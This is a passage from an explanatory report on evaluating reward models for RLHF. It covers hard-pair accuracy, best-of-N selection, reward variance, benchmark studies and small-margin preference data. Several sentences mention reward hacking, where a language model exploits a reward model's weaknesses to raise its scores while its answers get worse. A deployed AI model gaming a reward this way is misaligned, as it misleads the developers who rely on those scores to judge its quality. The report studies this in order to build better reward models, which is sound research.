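C has a small gap because it is barely better than guessing on either subset. A's gap grows after more training, although A improves on both subsets. A developer who tried to minimize the gap would choose C over A, and could reduce A's gap by making A worse on distinct pairs. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the two accuracies. A developer choosing between A and B for difficult questions should compare their accuracies on hard pairs, 68% and 56%.

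## Whether hard-pair accuracy predicts results in use

Accuracy on difficult tests is a fairly good predictor of how well a preference model picks the best of several responses. It is a weaker predictor of the results of training a language model, which also depend on how far apart the scores are and on what the language model writes. The evidence is indirect because the main studies compare scores on whole benchmarks with later results and don't separate distinct, ambiguous and hard pairs.

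### Picking the best of many responses

Picking the best response depends on the comparisons at the top of the ranking. Suppose a language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. Model P orders the best four responses at random and ranks every other pair correctly. Its expected accuracy is 97.5%, but it picks the best response only 25% of the time. Model Q always picks the best response but orders the other 15 at random, so its expected accuracy is only 56%.

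When a language model is good, its best few responses are all strong, so choosing between them means ranking hard or ambiguous pairs. Mistakes on hard pairs matter more because they can give the user a wrong answer, such as $48 when the correct answer is $50. A mistake on an ambiguous pair might give the user the second-best birthday message, which is almost as good as the best.

A preference model's rare mistakes can matter more when it chooses from more responses. Suppose half of a language model's answers are right, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but so polished that the preference model ranks them above everything else. If it always ranks right answers above plainly wrong ones, it is correct 98% of the time when comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Its chance of picking a right answer is 50% with one response and 90% with four, but only 72% with 32, because a larger set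 is more likely to include a polished wrong answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of decline on the coding test MBPP Plus, where many reward models made worse picks as the number of responses grew.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the responses those models picked. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs, with responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5, to make the test difficult. Other items require a model to rank one winning response above all of several losing ones. They then had reward models pick the best of five responses and measured the picks on outside tests of knowledge, helpfulness and safety.

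Reward models with high RMB scores tended to make better picks. Items with several losing responses generally predicted how good a model's picks were better than pairs did, while scores on the original RewardBench predicted this poorly. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs on which two large language models voted consistently, but this didn't improve the prediction, and they suspect it made the test easier. Their labels are far from perfect, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs.

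*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of best-of-N selection. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. The study also used 113 reward models to select among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average result on the seven tests was 0.87. Among the benchmark's sections, factuality, where the wrong responses often contain subtle errors, was the best single predictor.

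That correlation may reflect the difference between bad and good reward models more than differences among the good ones. It is 0.91 across the 17 reward models for which the paper lists individual results, but falls to 0.65 without the three that were deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels.

Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these gave so many correct responses that the ones picked hardly differed in quality. The 0.87 therefore doesn't cover selection among uniformly strong responses, where hard pairs should matter most.

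### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

RLHF training makes a language model's responses more likely when their scores are above average. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why how well a reward model will work in training can't be judged from accuracy alone.

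The quantity that accuracy misses is the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

variance = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the language model being trained, and E is the average over these pairs. Unlike accuracy, variance depends on the size of the difference between two rewards.

Suppose a language model gives one of two answers, each half the time. One reward model scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.49, and a second scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. If the language model has one adjustable number per answer, the first training step is 40 times as large with the second reward model.

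A slow start would matter little if training soon sped up. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't speed up quickly, because low variance also limits how fast the steps can grow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This minimum applies to improving the true quality of the responses as well as to raising the reward model's scores.

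A more accurate reward model can be worse for training. A reward model could rank every response correctly but give nearly the same score to all the responses that the language model is likely to write, which would make training extremely slow. Another reward model could give the best of 100 responses a very high score and rank the other 99 in reverse. It would be right on only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%, but training would quickly make the best response more likely.

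This is an extreme case. Razin and colleagues show that training can be fast or slow at almost any level of accuracy, not that accurate reward models are generally bad for training. Accuracy also protects against reward hacking, in which the language model gets higher rewards while its answers get worse. For best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

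If a reward model scores the correct answer to a discount problem, $50, only 0.01 above the wrong answer, $48, it gets full credit for ranking this hard pair, but training a language model on those scores will hardly favour the correct answer. If the same reward model adds 0.5 for a polished style, the language model will mostly learn to write in that style.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the random error in each training step, which is estimated from a sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, such rescaling didn't change the results. Because rescaling changes the variance, variances are comparable only between reward models that score on the same scale.

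### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Because human judgments would have been expensive, they used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia and from other models in UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, along with ArmoRM.

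| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training prompts with Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half with Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None with Pythia's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed model led to much slower improvement than less accurate models. In the first few passes, even the uncompressed true reward led to slower improvement than some of the imperfect reward models. With longer training, the imperfect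 models lost this advantage as the true reward levelled off or began to fall.

The negative correlations for accuracy come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers also note that the relationship varies with the reward models being compared. In a second experiment, they used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for these gains to carry over to the true reward.

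The proof that a language model can learn faster from a less accurate preference model assumes that the language model has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Real language models share parameters across responses, so making one answer more likely affects many others. The theory also assumes exact training steps, whereas real training estimates them from samples. The experiments avoid both simplifications and support the main prediction, but they use small language models and simulated preferences.

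### A test that looks at margins

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 takes the distance between scores into account. It has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. The subset's score combines both requirements. These scores are invented:

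| Reward model | Red | Blue | Green | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Gap between green and brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Both reward models rank all the right answers above "brown", but only the first model meets the second requirement. Training with the second model would do more to make the language model say "red" every time than to stop it from saying "brown".

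Ties resembles the ambiguous subset because neither of two correct answers, such as "red" and "green", deserves to win, but it doesn't require votes because the right answers are known. A model with a higher overall score can still score lower on Ties. The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 overall and scored 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averaged 80.5 and scored 90.6.

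Malik and colleagues found that Ties predicted best-of-N results less well than most other subsets. This comparison is a poor measure of the subset's value, because best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, and none of the seven tests checks whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike.

### What happened after training

Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure how different reward models affect a language model trained on their preferences. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a response from a random rank became the rejected one. They trained a copy of the language model with DPO on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where the copies and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes.

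The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original, which means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of them, rated 1176, was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that led RM-Bench's Hard comparisons in 2024 with 46.6%. The top score on hard pairs did not lead to a better copy here, although 46.6% is still a low score.

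The researchers then checked which benchmark measures predicted the ratings. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes was the best predictor, ahead of accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark votes and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena, so part of the correlation may reflect its users' tastes.

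Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted its results in use better than its average score did. Focusing on low category scores raised the correlation between accuracy and those results to as much as 0.80, and nearly every other measure showed the same pattern. They suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training. This is probably the best support for reporting hard pairs separately, because a strong score on easy pairs can hide such a weakness. However, their "hard" category refers to difficult prompts, which can still have one obviously better answer.

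Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the rewards themselves. Before PPO training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with training prompts similar to those in PPO | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
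| Two from the Tulu family, with different training prompts | 65.8 and 67.1 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three with reversed training labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the language model. Another reward model, with reversed training labels and a benchmark score of 41.4, gave a better result than the top scorer (56.4 against 54.5). Across all 17 models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but without the three deliberately bad ones it is −0.72. Among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, with no clear effect on the language model. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out very bad reward models, but not for choosing between decent ones.

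Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from the same family as the language model. They saw the same pattern with RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

### Why the studies disagree

In the studies of selection, accuracy on difficult benchmarks with several responses per prompt predicts best-of-N results. The two training studies reach different conclusions about how useful accuracy is, which the training method may partly explain. Frick and colleagues used the reward scores only to rank responses and build pairs, so the distance between scores had no effect on training. That distance does affect training in PPO, so the variance argument applies to the RewardBench 2 experiment but not to theirs.

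This may also explain why a family mismatch did less harm in the DPO experiment. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family than the Llama model it was used to train, yet the resulting copy had the third-highest rating, 1204. The studies also measured different outcomes, and chatbot users may like an answer with improved style even if its mathematics is no better.

The studies also disagree about the original RewardBench. Frick and colleagues found that its scores correlated negatively with their final ratings, and Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted best-of-N results poorly. Among the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, however, its scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores. The choice of models probably contributes to this disagreement. Frick and colleagues used models from the top of the RewardBench ranking, where differences are small and developers may have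 tuned their models to the test. The 17 models included deliberately bad ones, which any reasonable benchmark would rank last.

### Pairs the language model would not write

A benchmark usually takes its responses from many language models, but a reward model used to train a language model scores only that model's responses. A single language model would rarely produce a contrast like that between the GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B answers paired in RewardBench. Accuracy on such pairs can be misleading. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained without Pythia's responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on Pythia's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile were less effective for training language models and tended to cause reward hacking.

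Reward models also tend to favour responses from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked responses from their own family higher than other reward models did. A hard subset with many responses from one family could therefore give some reward models an advantage unrelated to difficulty.

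Artificial errors can make hard pairs less realistic. Malik and colleagues took some of the wrong responses in their factuality items from ordinary answers and got others by telling a language model to make subtle mistakes. Items with only ordinary mistakes were the hardest for reward models. A reward model that detects planted errors may therefore miss the ones a language model makes without being told to.

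The correctness test by Frick and colleagues avoids both problems. They took questions with checkable answers, sampled 32 responses to each from one language model, and generally dropped questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They then paired right and wrong responses to the same question. The best reward model ranked 69% of these pairs correctly on average, and several were close to chance on code.

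A developer can build hard pairs the same way from the language model about to be trained, and measure reward variance on the same responses. The developer needs to replace the pairs as training goes on, because the language model's mistakes change. The best reward model can also differ from one language model to another, as Razin and colleagues found with their four public reward models.

### Difficult pairs as training data

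Hard pairs make a good test because they expose a model's weaknesses, but they aren't necessarily good training data, since the model may not be able to learn from them.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divides UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, were best with the largest-gap pairs and worst with the smallest-gap pairs. The paper cites several 2025 methods that discard small-gap pairs for this reason.

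One suspected cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. The loss can still fall, because it depends only on how the difference between their log-probabilities changes. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 5, the difference shifts by 3 in favor of the chosen response. When the two responses share most of their words, it is hard to make one less likely without affecting the other.

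The alternative, MixDPO, first uses DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, then uses the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response. Adding this second stage improved the results, which shows that the chosen responses are good examples to copy. Because supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected responses, the improvement is not evidence that the model learned anything from comparing the two.

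Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a DPO-trained model to compute a margin for each pair, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and trained both reward models and language models on them. Across four datasets, this selection method beat five others, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

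They attribute this to DPO giving more weight to pairs with small margins. They also argue that a pair is most informative when the model gives the two responses about even odds of being preferred, but this holds only if the label is reliable. For the birthday pair, even odds are correct, and one more vote adds almost no information about quality.

The method ranks pairs by signed margin, most negative first, so it starts with pairs on which the selecting model prefers the rejected response. In the earlier example of circular sorting, with 5% wrong labels and a sorting model that is right 90% of the time, such disagreements would make up 14% of all pairs, enough to fill the selected 10%, and about a third of them would be mislabelled. Training on such pairs can harm a reward model. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained one on the lowest-margin fifth of HH-RLHF, it was less accurate than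 guessing.

The two papers may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. A small rating gap means the rater saw little difference between the responses, so many of those pairs are probably ambiguous. A small model margin means a model scored the responses similarly, even if the rater saw a large difference. A rater who checked the arithmetic could give the responses in the discount pair ratings of 10 and 2, and the pair could still have a negative margin because the model scores the worked solution higher. Selecting by model margin would keep this pair as difficult, while sorting by ratings would class it as easy.

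What a difficult pair teaches also depends on why its margin is small:

| Reason for the small or negative margin | Likely effect of DPO | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The label names the worse response | The model learns the wrong preference | Reverse the label or drop the pair |
| The responses are equally good | The model learns an arbitrary preference | Train on it as a tie, or copy a good response |
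| The label is right but the difference is hard to see | The model may learn a distinction it lacks | Keep the pair |

Selecting difficult pairs would help training if most of the dataset's labels were reliable, but hurt it if the labels were noisy. A direct test would be to train one copy of a language model on expert-checked hard pairs and another on the same number of ambiguous pairs, with the same loss. If only the hard pairs helped, developers would have good reason to check the labels on small-margin pairs before discarding those pairs.
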